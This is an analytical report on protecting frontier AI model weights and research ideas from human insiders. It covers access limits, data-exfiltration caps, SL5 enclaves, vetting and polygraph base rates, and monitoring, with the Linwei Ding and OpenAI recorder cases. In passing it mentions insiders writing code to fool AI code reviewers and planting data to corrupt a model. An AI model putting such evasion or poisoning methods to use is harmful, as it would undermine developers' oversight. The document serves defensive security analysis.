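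A two-person rule works best after the developer has cut the access list. With 3,000 people and a p of 1 in 10,000, the rule would lower the yearly chance from 26% to 3.7% if people turn traitor independently, a factor of seven. For the 50 people in the earlier example, the factor is about forty, because a traitor in a small group is less likely to have a second traitor to work with.

### Capping how much data can leave

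If outgoing connections are slow, a thief needs time to move the weights out: the amount of data he needs divided by the rate at which it can leave. But he may need much less than the whole file. RAND notes that a model still works decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which is 100 GB for a one-terabyte model.

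| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the weights' size a year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |
| 1 GB a month for one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month each for 50 researchers who pool what they take | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |

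RAND gives both the monthly quota for researchers and the limit of 50 accounts as examples. One researcher with that quota is no threat to a model that loses its commercial value within months, but fifty working together could be. Their quotas would add up to 60% of the model's size a year, far above the 1% that RAND suggests for the same kind of interface. So the total cap matters more than the individual quotas, at least until models grow much larger.

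The SL5 cap also looks oddly high. It equals 5% a year only for a 12-terabyte model, and for a one-terabyte model it is twelve times as high as the SL4 cap. However, the SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5, and several people must approve anything taken out of the isolated network.

RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought they would do little good and seriously harm legitimate work. The second group has a point about the harm to public products. At about four bytes per token, a cap of 50 GB a year allows some 12 billion tokens of text, far less than a popular service can produce. But researchers who send home a few graphs a day should hardly notice the same cap.

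Anthropic had installed preliminary controls of this kind by May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement accompanying the report, described them as more specific to protecting weights than the company's other measures, which mostly followed established practice elsewhere. Anthropic said that setting limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It expected the limits to become low enough to make stealing a model before anyone noticed very difficult, which implies that the limits weren't yet low enough. It was also still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and it doesn't claim that its ASL-3 standard stops sophisticated insiders or those working for a state.

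### Sealing off the most sensitive work

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is the task force's most detailed published plan. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It assumes the attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars.

The plan starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail, and transfers too large for that limit have to go on encrypted drives. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there interactively. AI models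 can run research experiments outside the enclaves, on closely confined machines. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times.

These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, since the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could instead carry drives between the sites once a day. They are unsure whether encrypted long-distance connections could withstand attacks by a state, and they invite evidence on this.

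A model on such a network can't answer questions from the public. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, because a model might then be worth more inside the company than as a product. For public use, RAND proposes a sealed device that holds the weights, answers queries and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

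Part of the technology exists as confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip is using it. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and the tamper-proof device eighth. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial products don't promise to withstand a physical attack. They want AI companies to press for changes now because chips take years to design.

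### The people who run the controls

Someone has to maintain the approval system, and that person may be able to alter it to approve their own requests. Snowden had the same kind of advantage as an administrator. RAND warns that a two-person rule is useless if the software has an override button or if someone can edit the protected files directly.

At higher security levels, RAND calls for limits enforced by physical equipment instead of software. An administrator cannot make a low-capacity cable carry more data by changing a setting, and nobody can edit a log sent over a one-way connection to a separate network. An insider has to get to the machines in person to get around these controls, and at SL4 even two people cannot reach the machines without further approval.

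The developer still has to trust whoever designs and installs the equipment. But it can choose people who have no access to the weights, and a replaced cable is easier to find than a changed line of code. At SL5, the developer would frequently (for example, once a week) inspect every device on the isolated network for drill holes and swapped cables.

Reviewing every change also takes a lot of staff time, so Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, so it may be less likely to approve changes out of habit. However, an insider could try to deceive it, and Thiergart and colleagues list code written to fool AI reviewers among the attacks they expect.

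### Sabotage of training

Caps on outgoing data don't stop an insider from sabotaging a model, because sabotage doesn't require taking anything out. A harmful change can also be very small. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart gave sabotage as a reason to protect AI developers even after their rivals have caught up. Thiergart worries most about the period when AI systems do much of the research, because a company that lost a few weeks then might never recover its position. Sabotage could also gradually waste a developer's resources without anyone noticing.

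A second reviewer provides some protection, as does routinely comparing running software with a locked reference copy, which RAND requires at SL3. The comparison catches changes that nobody approved, but not a bad change that a reviewer approved, such as a poor choice of training data that looks like an ordinary research decision.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model. They admit that the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers. Screening also covers only outside data, so an insider can still tamper with data after it has passed.

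Some defences against theft could make sabotage easier. At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could exploit a recovery system. But an insider could then destroy the model by destroying the only keys. A developer that adopts this rule should therefore make sure that no single person can delete a key, for the same reason that no single person should be able to use one.

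### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

With a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour on outgoing data, stealing a model would take centuries. But the cap would still let out about 65,000 words of plain text every hour, more than enough to explain most research methods. Thiergart points out that some important secrets are only a couple of lines of code.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, estimates the value of such ideas from the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so better methods alone had roughly the same effect as tripling computing power each year.

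Developers can gather weights onto a few guarded servers, but they can't do the same with ideas, which are spread across code, conversation and memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such ideas. The people they consulted rated human routes, such as casual conversations and weak internal procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A thief who gets the weights may also learn some of the methods behind them, so protecting the ideas requires protecting the weights too.

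The main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work needs. Suppose 300 researchers all know ten valuable methods, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year. There is then a 26% chance that at least one of them will betray the company that year, and any traitor could give away all ten methods. If the company splits the researchers into ten teams of 30, each knowing only one method, the chance that a traitor can give away any particular method falls to 3%. A betrayal somewhere in the company is as likely as before, but each traitor can give away only one method.

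Knowledge is rarely divided so cleanly between teams. Research directors need to know what several teams are doing, and an idea often becomes useful when someone combines it with another team's. People on different teams also talk about their work at lunch. A foreign service that wanted all ten methods could target the few people who oversee everything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for ideas, using the same classes of attacker as RAND's original scale. They consider the first two levels good basic practice that many developers may already follow. The third adds formal labels for sensitive information, separate parts of the network and a programme for detecting insider threats, and they think a fairly normal company could manage it. The fourth and fifth could require isolated offices shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards,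 and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Developers might need government help to put such measures in place.

They conclude that protecting ideas is harder than protecting weights but "not intractable", because a developer can substantially reduce the risk. This modest claim is consistent with the history of Los Alamos.

### What the restrictions cost

Almost everyone who proposes these measures admits that they slow research. The argument that they slow it too much starts with the competitive pressure that Ladish described. People who can't discuss their work also miss ideas and repeat one another's mistakes. Thiergart, who wants developers to be able to reach SL5, says that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

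The restrictions would also hinder some work that makes AI safer. Interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights, so under the draft standard they would have to work inside the enclaves, with no interactive coding. Outside researchers would probably find it harder to examine a model at all. The benefits are also uncertain. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the measures that do the most damage to collaboration and culture, and RAND reports widely varying estimates of both their costs and their value.

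A rough calculation can help identify which measures are worth the delay they cause. Suppose that a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and that a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If security slows research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If protecting the lead were the only purpose, the security would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of a theft by at least 30 percentage points.

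If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company, cutting access from 3,000 people to 50 lowers the chance of a betrayal from 26% to 0.5%. On these assumptions, the cut would be worth a slowdown of up to 8.5%, which is a lot for a measure that mostly affects people who don't need the weights. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each of the 50 people, adding the two-person rule lowers the overall risk by a little over four percentage points, which is worth about five days of progress a year. Approving those people's requests should take much less time than that. Sealed buildings and divided research teams are far more burdensome, and a company that already has a short access list may gain too little to justify them on commercial grounds alone.

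The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everybody else, which is the main reason to go further. A company doesn't bear most of that harm, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing it. This is an argument for public money or a rule that binds every developer. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted want government to invest jointly with companies in measures that no company can justify commercially, though some of the paper's authors work for a security firm that could profit from such spending. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

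A developer can also delay much of the disruption to its researchers' work. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding that they need it. Until it switches, a company would pay for suitable buildings and hardware, but its researchers could mostly keep working as they do now. The plan depends on somebody recognising the dangerous model six months in advance, and it doesn't protect ideas that have already spread through the company.

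The objection that strict security is too burdensome has a fairly convincing answer for the weights, because narrow interfaces and strict rules in a few rooms leave most of the company unaffected. The answer is much weaker for ideas, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity because the restrictions have to cover everyday conversations and documents. If Thiergart is right that strict compartmentalisation is too burdensome for companies, they could protect their weights well and still lose many of the methods used to produce them.

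## Screening people for sensitive work

A developer that has cut its access list to 50 people still has to choose those 50. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and vulnerabilities before giving them access. It aims to make betrayal less likely, whereas access limits and two-person rules reduce what a traitor can do.

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures that an organisation takes before it trusts someone, measures it takes afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and culture that support both. Before hiring, an organisation might verify an applicant's documents, confirm past jobs and degrees, and check for a criminal record, serious debts, psychological problems or links to hostile groups. Once the person has access, it can repeat those checks and watch for unusual behaviour at work.

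### What employers and governments may check

Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. Checks for a US security clearance go much further, and some posts also require a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while the person answers questions.

| Subject | Typical commercial check | US security clearance |
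|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents | Documents and fingerprints |
| Past conduct | Criminal record, previous jobs | The same, plus drug use, social media and interviews with people who know the applicant |
| Money | Sometimes a credit check | Debts and general financial stability |
| Foreign ties | Usually nothing | Contacts and travel |
| Polygraph | Illegal for most private employers | For some posts |
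| Penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Sometimes prosecution |

Since 1988, federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, though IT World Canada notes that employees of government contractors often have to go through government screening. Disability law limits what a company may ask about an applicant's health, and some states restrict credit checks. With the applicant's consent, an employer can still learn a good deal, such as by interviewing former colleagues at length. But it can't search intelligence files, so it may never learn that an applicant's old friend works for a foreign spy service.

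The draft SL5 standard proposes five levels of sensitivity, with ordinary checks at the lowest and interviews with the applicant and verified references at the top two. Only people at the highest level could enter the most protected areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of a security clearance that the private sector can manage, but they list whether it is good enough against states as an open question.

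Gekker and colleagues suggest that government could help by extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or by running selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

American biologists already go through something like the second option. Anyone who wants unescorted access to certain dangerous pathogens must pass a federal Security Risk Assessment, even though nearly all the research is unclassified and much of it happens at universities. The scientist provides fingerprints and answers questions about crimes, drugs and mental health, and the government searches its criminal, terrorism and immigration databases. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) describes the process in detail. It is much narrower than a clearance, but it shows that the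 government can check people in private institutions without making their work secret, if Congress passes a law for it.

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a full security clearance can require researchers to disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and to get approval before travelling to a conference abroad. A researcher with offers from three companies may well choose one that doesn't require a clearance.

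### Why a test for spies flags so many innocent people

Spies are so rare that most people who fail even a fairly accurate test are loyal. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. An examiner who fails people for weak signs of deception catches more spies, but also fails more innocent people, than one who counts only strong signs. The last two rows of the table follow from the Council's figures.

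| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

Before the test, the chance that any given employee was a spy was 1 in 1,000. Passing the strict version hardly changes that, so an agency that relaxes because somebody has passed is making a mistake. The general formula for the chance that a person who fails is a spy is:

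sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate of spies, s is the share of spies who fail and f is the share of innocent people who fail. In the sensitive setting, b is 0.1%, s is 80% and f is 16%. For spies to make up half of those who fail, the test would have to catch the same eight spies while wrongly flagging only about 1 innocent person in 1,250.

The Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. It drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and mostly about mock crimes, where the person knows exactly what they are lying about. A screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, is vaguer. A trained agent may also be able to alter the bodily responses that the machine records. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Even so, six years later the Congressional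 Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still gave Congress options ranging from expanding the department's programme to abolishing it.

One argument for keeping the polygraph is that people fear it. The Council thought polygraphs probably deter some security violations, put off some unsuitable applicants and prompt some confessions. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, so it doesn't have to be accurate. But the same belief can lead managers to neglect other precautions. Aldrich Ames passed his polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

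Other warning signs are also weak predictors, because so few people become insider threats. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. If a trait doubles an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, then 9,998 of every 10,000 people with the trait will still stay loyal that year.

Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap test with a more accurate one. The Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph and no serious studies of combining screening methods. If a second test were as accurate as the first and independent of it, the sensitive setting would leave about 6 spies and 256 innocent people under suspicion. In practice, someone who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next, so the second test would clear fewer people.

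A short access list makes the problem much easier to handle. If 50 people took the test, the sensitive setting would flag about eight innocent people, and there would probably be no spy among the 50. A developer could skip the test and investigate all 50 thoroughly, which an agency with 10,000 employees can't do.

### Whether reliability screening works

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several people in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI's investigation focused on American scientists. The government later asked NSABB, its advisory board on biosecurity, whether everyone who works with dangerous pathogens should go through a reliability programme like the one for nuclear weapons handlers.

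The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against such screening in 2009. The board reviewed psychological tests, clearances, credit checks and medical examinations, and found little evidence that any of them could identify people likely to do harm. Psychological tests can detect serious mental illness, but the board thought identifying malicious intent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debts, affairs and foreign contacts might make a person easier to coerce, but nobody could say at what point they made someone a security risk. The board found credit checks almost uninformative because the finances of graduate students and professors differ so much.

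The board also worried that heavy screening would drive talented scientists out of the field or the country. It even suggested that screening could increase the risk from insiders by isolating researchers from their colleagues. The people it consulted repeatedly recommended engaged leadership and close teamwork instead, but the report offers little evidence that those work either.

Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the existing federal check. NSABB took this as a sign that institutions were already screening out unsuitable people or that the check deterred them from applying. The rate would also be this low if the check missed most of the people who posed a risk. Nobody had briefed the board on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel reliability, even though that case had prompted the question of reliability screening.

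Screening may work despite the lack of evidence for it. Insider attacks are so rare that even a good programme could run for decades without anyone being able to show that it worked, and nobody can count the people it turned away who would have done harm. Failures are easier to document. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. NSABB's later guidance, as summarised by the Virtual Biosecurity Center, tells institutions to assess whether their measures work and what side effects they have. That is sensible advice for an AI developer, which would otherwise copy a clearance process without knowing which parts are useful.

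### Repeating the checks after hiring

A check before hiring can't find problems that start later. The US government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, but it has moved towards continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search records for problems such as a new arrest or a large debt. By 2009, the FBI was doing a simple version of this for pathogen researchers. It received an automatic notice if one was arrested, and it had begun checking their names against terrorism and other databases about every six months.

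Gekker and colleagues want AI developers to repeat checks periodically and whenever someone gains significantly more access. The second rule is useful because an employee may join in a junior role, where a light check is reasonable, and get access to the model weights three years later.

Good public evaluations of continuous vetting are hard to find, so it is unclear how many insiders it has caught that older methods would have missed. It should flag a bankruptcy or an arrest sooner, but it can't detect things that never enter a database, such as a friendship with a foreign agent or a grudge about a promotion. Jack Teixeira's colleagues had seen warning signs that they did not fully report and that court or credit records would not have shown.

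In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, said that AI was cutting some checks from months to hours. An official said the agency was trying to have AI make many tiny decisions and then pass the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

Faster checks would remove one of the main objections to vetting AI researchers, which is that they may not wait months for a job. Faster checks would not necessarily be more accurate, and developers may be tempted to run them more often, which would produce more false alarms. If an automated check wrongly flagged 1% of people each time, running it monthly on 3,000 employees would generate about 360 false alarms a year. The human reviewer would need enough time to consider each person's case, and might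 instead start dismissing all the alarms.

### Applicants with somebody else's identity

North Korea has placed many of its citizens in remote IT jobs at American companies, mainly to earn money for the state. Gekker and colleagues describe how operatives use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get hired. Helpers in the United States sometimes run "laptop farms", keeping the company's computers at a local address so that the worker seems to be logging in from there. In 2025, one helper in Arizona was sentenced to more than eight years in prison for taking part in a scheme that placed workers at over 300 companies.

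KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to resist phishing, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired such a worker. He had passed four video interviews, and he passed a background check because he was using the identity of a real American with a clean record. KnowBe4 became suspicious when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and said he had not accessed any of its data.

An ordinary background check shows whether the person named on the application has a criminal record, but not whether the applicant is that person. KnowBe4's new employee was using someone else's name, so more thorough research into that name would have made the employee look even more trustworthy. Employers can fix this fairly cheaply by meeting the applicant, comparing their face and fingerprints with official records, and handing over the laptop in person.

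These cases mostly show that companies skipped a basic step when hiring moved online, though some people take them as proof that vetting is hopeless. A developer could stop most remote impostors by allowing access to its weights only inside its own buildings, but this would not stop a foreign intelligence service from sending someone with a real degree and no record of contact with spies.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

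OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Several Trump administration officials have called technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, alleging that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, has raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies more generally, Mint reported.

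AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers, defined as roughly the top fifth, come from China. The estimate classifies people by where they earned their first degree, and some of those it counts as Chinese will have become American citizens. It also does not measure how many Chinese citizens work at American AI developers. Still, a company that refused to hire anyone from China would almost certainly give up a large share of the best candidates.

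Those who want restrictions have reasons other than prejudice. A government can threaten an employee's parents or siblings in its country, and this works even on someone who is loyal to the company and dislikes that government. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Group membership can also be a warning sign, as it was with Indira Gandhi's bodyguards.

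But citizenship is a poor guide to who will be a spy. Ames, Hanssen and Snowden were all American citizens with clearances. Of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was a German-born British citizen, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were born in New York. In 2022, a jury found that Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who worked at Twitter, had spied for Saudi Arabia on its government's critics. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars.

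Herbig's count of 138 spies with clearances shows that citizens with clearances do spy, but it can't show whether foreign nationals would spy more often, because her study covered only Americans. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison for technology companies, and prosecutions are a biased source if investigators look harder at people from some countries than at others.

In October 2026 the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recorder in a company conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident, so a ban aimed at Chinese nationals would not have affected him. A court filing mentions a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. His lawyer called the alleged conduct out of character and noted that the charge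 is illegal recording, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

Excluding people by origin is also unfair to nearly everyone it affects, and American law generally forbids private employers from doing it. It can backfire too. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Five years later the United States let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

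Invented numbers can illustrate how much a ban on foreign nationals could achieve. Suppose that 50 people have access to the weights. Twenty are foreign nationals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year, and 30 are citizens, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. The yearly chance of at least one betrayal is then 2.6%. Replacing the 20 with equally reliable citizens lowers it to 1%, although there was a 98% chance that all 20 would have stayed loyal that year. If the company instead keeps them and adopts a two-person rule, and a traitor finds a willing partner one time in ten, the chance of a successful betrayal falls to about 0.3%. Adding the ban to the two-person rule would lower it only to 0.1%.

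Companies have options between a ban and ignoring the problem. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that AI companies can adapt the technology control plans that other industries use. American export rules can require a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign employee, so a company's plan sets out who may see what. Vetting is a key element of these plans. An employer can also ask every candidate for sensitive work, whatever their nationality, about close relatives abroad and contacts with foreign officials. This would cover American citizens whose parents live under an authoritarian government and spare foreign nationals without such ties from suspicion based on nationality alone.

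Even that approach needs care. The National Research Council warned that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the same polygraph responses as people who are lying. An employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat to their family also has a strong reason to hide it.

### How much screening can lower the risk

Most known insiders turned after they joined, which limits what a check before hiring can catch. In the earlier example of 3,000 employees, ten were much riskier than the rest, and the yearly chance of at least one betrayal was 12%. If eight of those ten ran into trouble only after they were hired, a perfect check before hiring would find the other two and cut the chance to 10%. Repeated checks that found five of the ten would cut it to about 8%.

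Screening usefully reduces the risk from insiders, and a developer can do it at fairly low cost by concentrating on the few people with the most access. It should catch applicants with false identities, serious undisclosed crimes or known links to foreign intelligence, and it probably deters some people with something to hide from applying. But an organisation with no other defence would still need luck every year to avoid harm from an insider.

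Screening is weakest against agents whom a foreign service has prepared. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting as evidence that an insider attack is less likely, but says even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk because foreign agents are difficult to catch. It cites the Axios news report on insider threats for this, so the claim is more an expert judgement than a finding. The claim does fit the espionage record, in which several of the most damaging spies had passed every check their agencies gave them.

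## Noticing and stopping an insider

Many insiders turn against their employer only after they have passed its checks, so an organisation also needs to notice a theft while it is happening. Detecting theft quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately, because an insider who goes unnoticed can keep stealing each new model.

### From a log entry to a locked account

Detection usually starts with logs, the records that computers keep of who opened, copied or sent which file. Logs are useful only if somebody reads them or software compares them with rules and each person's habits. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, a law firm's analysis of the Linwei Ding case, lists events that could trigger alerts, such as unusually large downloads, work at odd hours, uploads to cloud storage and the connection of an unauthorised device. McConnell recommends combining these with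 signs from outside the computer system, such as an employee's undisclosed business or travel that doesn't fit the job.

Insiders are hard to spot because most of what they do is allowed. An engineer who opens a design document for work leaves the same log entry as one who plans to sell it. The difference tends to appear later, when the second engineer moves the document somewhere his work doesn't require.

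Colleagues notice things that don't appear in logs, such as a grudge or sudden wealth, but they may keep quiet if they expect an overreaction, as some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues did. An employer will probably get more reports if most of them lead to help, for instance with debts, and few lead to an investigation.

Security staff can also sweep rooms for hidden devices. If they sweep a room every week and always find any device there, one planted at a random time stays in place for three and a half days on average. With monthly sweeps, the average is about 15 days. Sweeps don't help against a person who listens and remembers what was said.

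After an alert, an investigator looks for an innocent explanation, often by checking whether the transfer was part of the person's work. If there isn't one, the company has to decide when to cut off access. Acting immediately limits the loss but warns the suspect, who may destroy evidence or leave the country. Waiting lets investigators look for accomplices and other copies, but the suspect may keep stealing. Permissions that expire automatically, like those Anthropic uses for its model weights, make this choice a little easier, because a delayed renewal may look like ordinary bureaucracy.

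### How many innocent people a monitor flags

Suppose one person in a company of 3,000 is stealing secrets. Each month, a monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and wrongly flags 1% of the other employees. It produces an average of about 30 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a month. The table compares this with a group of 50 and an agency of three million, each with one thief, and assumes checking an alarm takes four hours.

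| People monitored | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is true | Hours of checking a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 65% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 3% | 124 |
| 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.003% | 120,000 |

One full-time investigator could handle the company's alarms, whereas the agency would need about 750. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, which would probably have more than one thief. If thieves were as common there as in the company, it would have a thousand of them, and 3% of its alarms would be true, the same share as in the company. The difficulty is that thieves are rare, and it is greatest when a large organisation is looking for one particular person.

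Acting on alarms that are 97% likely to be false can still make sense, because an investigator can usually find out whether an alarm is real. With a suspicious upload, unlike a failed polygraph test, the investigator can check which file went where and ask whether anyone had approved it.

Assuming that there is always one active thief also makes the monitor look better than it is. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, a company of 3,000 gets a new thief only about once every three years. In that time, the monitor would produce about 1,200 false alarms. A large AI developer could easily check them all, provided that its investigators don't tire of false alarms as the guards at Y-12 did.

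Monitoring works best against thefts that take a long time. If a cap on outgoing data forces a thief to spend two months copying a model, a monitor with a 50% chance of noticing the theft each month has a 75% chance of noticing it overall, if the months are independent. Monitoring has hardly any chance of catching an employee who describes a training method to a friend over dinner.

### How Linwei Ding went unnoticed

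Independence is an optimistic assumption, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google illustrates. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the dates from his indictment. He began sending confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files describing the chips, networks and software Google uses to train large AI models. Google noticed him in December 2023, about eighteen months after the first upload.

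A monitor with a 10% chance of catching him each month would have had a 69% chance over those eleven months, and one with a 90% monthly chance would almost certainly have caught him. The most likely explanation is that Google's monitoring could barely detect what he was doing, so continuing for more months added little to his risk of being caught. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported the allegation that he had evaded Google's data loss prevention systems, which look for sensitive files leaving the company. A monitor's average catch rate is a poor guide to its chance of catching a thief who knows what it looks for.

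According to the 2024 indictment, Google first noticed on 2 December 2023 that Ding had uploaded further files while he was in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then cut off his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

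The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs all along, but nobody had a reason to look for it. Google was lucky that Ding advertised his company in public. It also helped that Google kept its old logs, because deleting them after a year would have erased the record of the first seven months of uploads.

The first round of questions did not stop him either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so the download apparently came after the investigator had spoken to him. An investigator who responds to a true alarm by accepting a plausible explanation, without checking the person's past activity, can end up only warning the thief.

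There were other signs that something was wrong. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding did not tell Google about his links to two Chinese companies, and that he began joining investor meetings for one of them around December 2022. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting his start-up, an intern used his identification card at Google to make it look as if he was in the office. If he was logging in from China on those days, a simple comparison of the door and network records could have revealed the discrepancy.

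A search for employees with foreign job offers would not have caught Ding at the start. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he began the uploads around May 2022 and was in talks about a foreign job around June, although Axios reported in 2024 that the thefts began in 2021, after such an offer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government. The trade-secret convictions stand. An eleven-day trial could not establish whom he meant to help, so a security team in 2022 could hardly have done so and would have done better to look for the theft itself.

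On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, he is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. Somebody who hopes to found a valuable company might risk a sentence of that length, particularly if they think they are unlikely to be caught. However, his lawyers argued that he had lost his career and might have to leave the country, and those losses may deter other engineers more than the prison term.

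Google's monitoring may do better in other cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes accusations that three engineers conspired to steal secrets from Google and other companies and moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. McConnell writes that in this case, too, suspicious activity was discovered and prosecutors learned of it promptly. Neither case helps much in estimating the share of insiders Google catches, because the ones it misses do not appear in court.

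### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, in October 2026. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, and the case has not yet gone to trial. The following account of his conduct is based on allegations by prosecutors and OpenAI.

OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. The Justice Department says Alfozan installed it around 28 September, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports, so the team found it in about two days, much faster than Google's eighteen months. It is unclear whether the team found it in a routine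 sweep or by chance, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the success.

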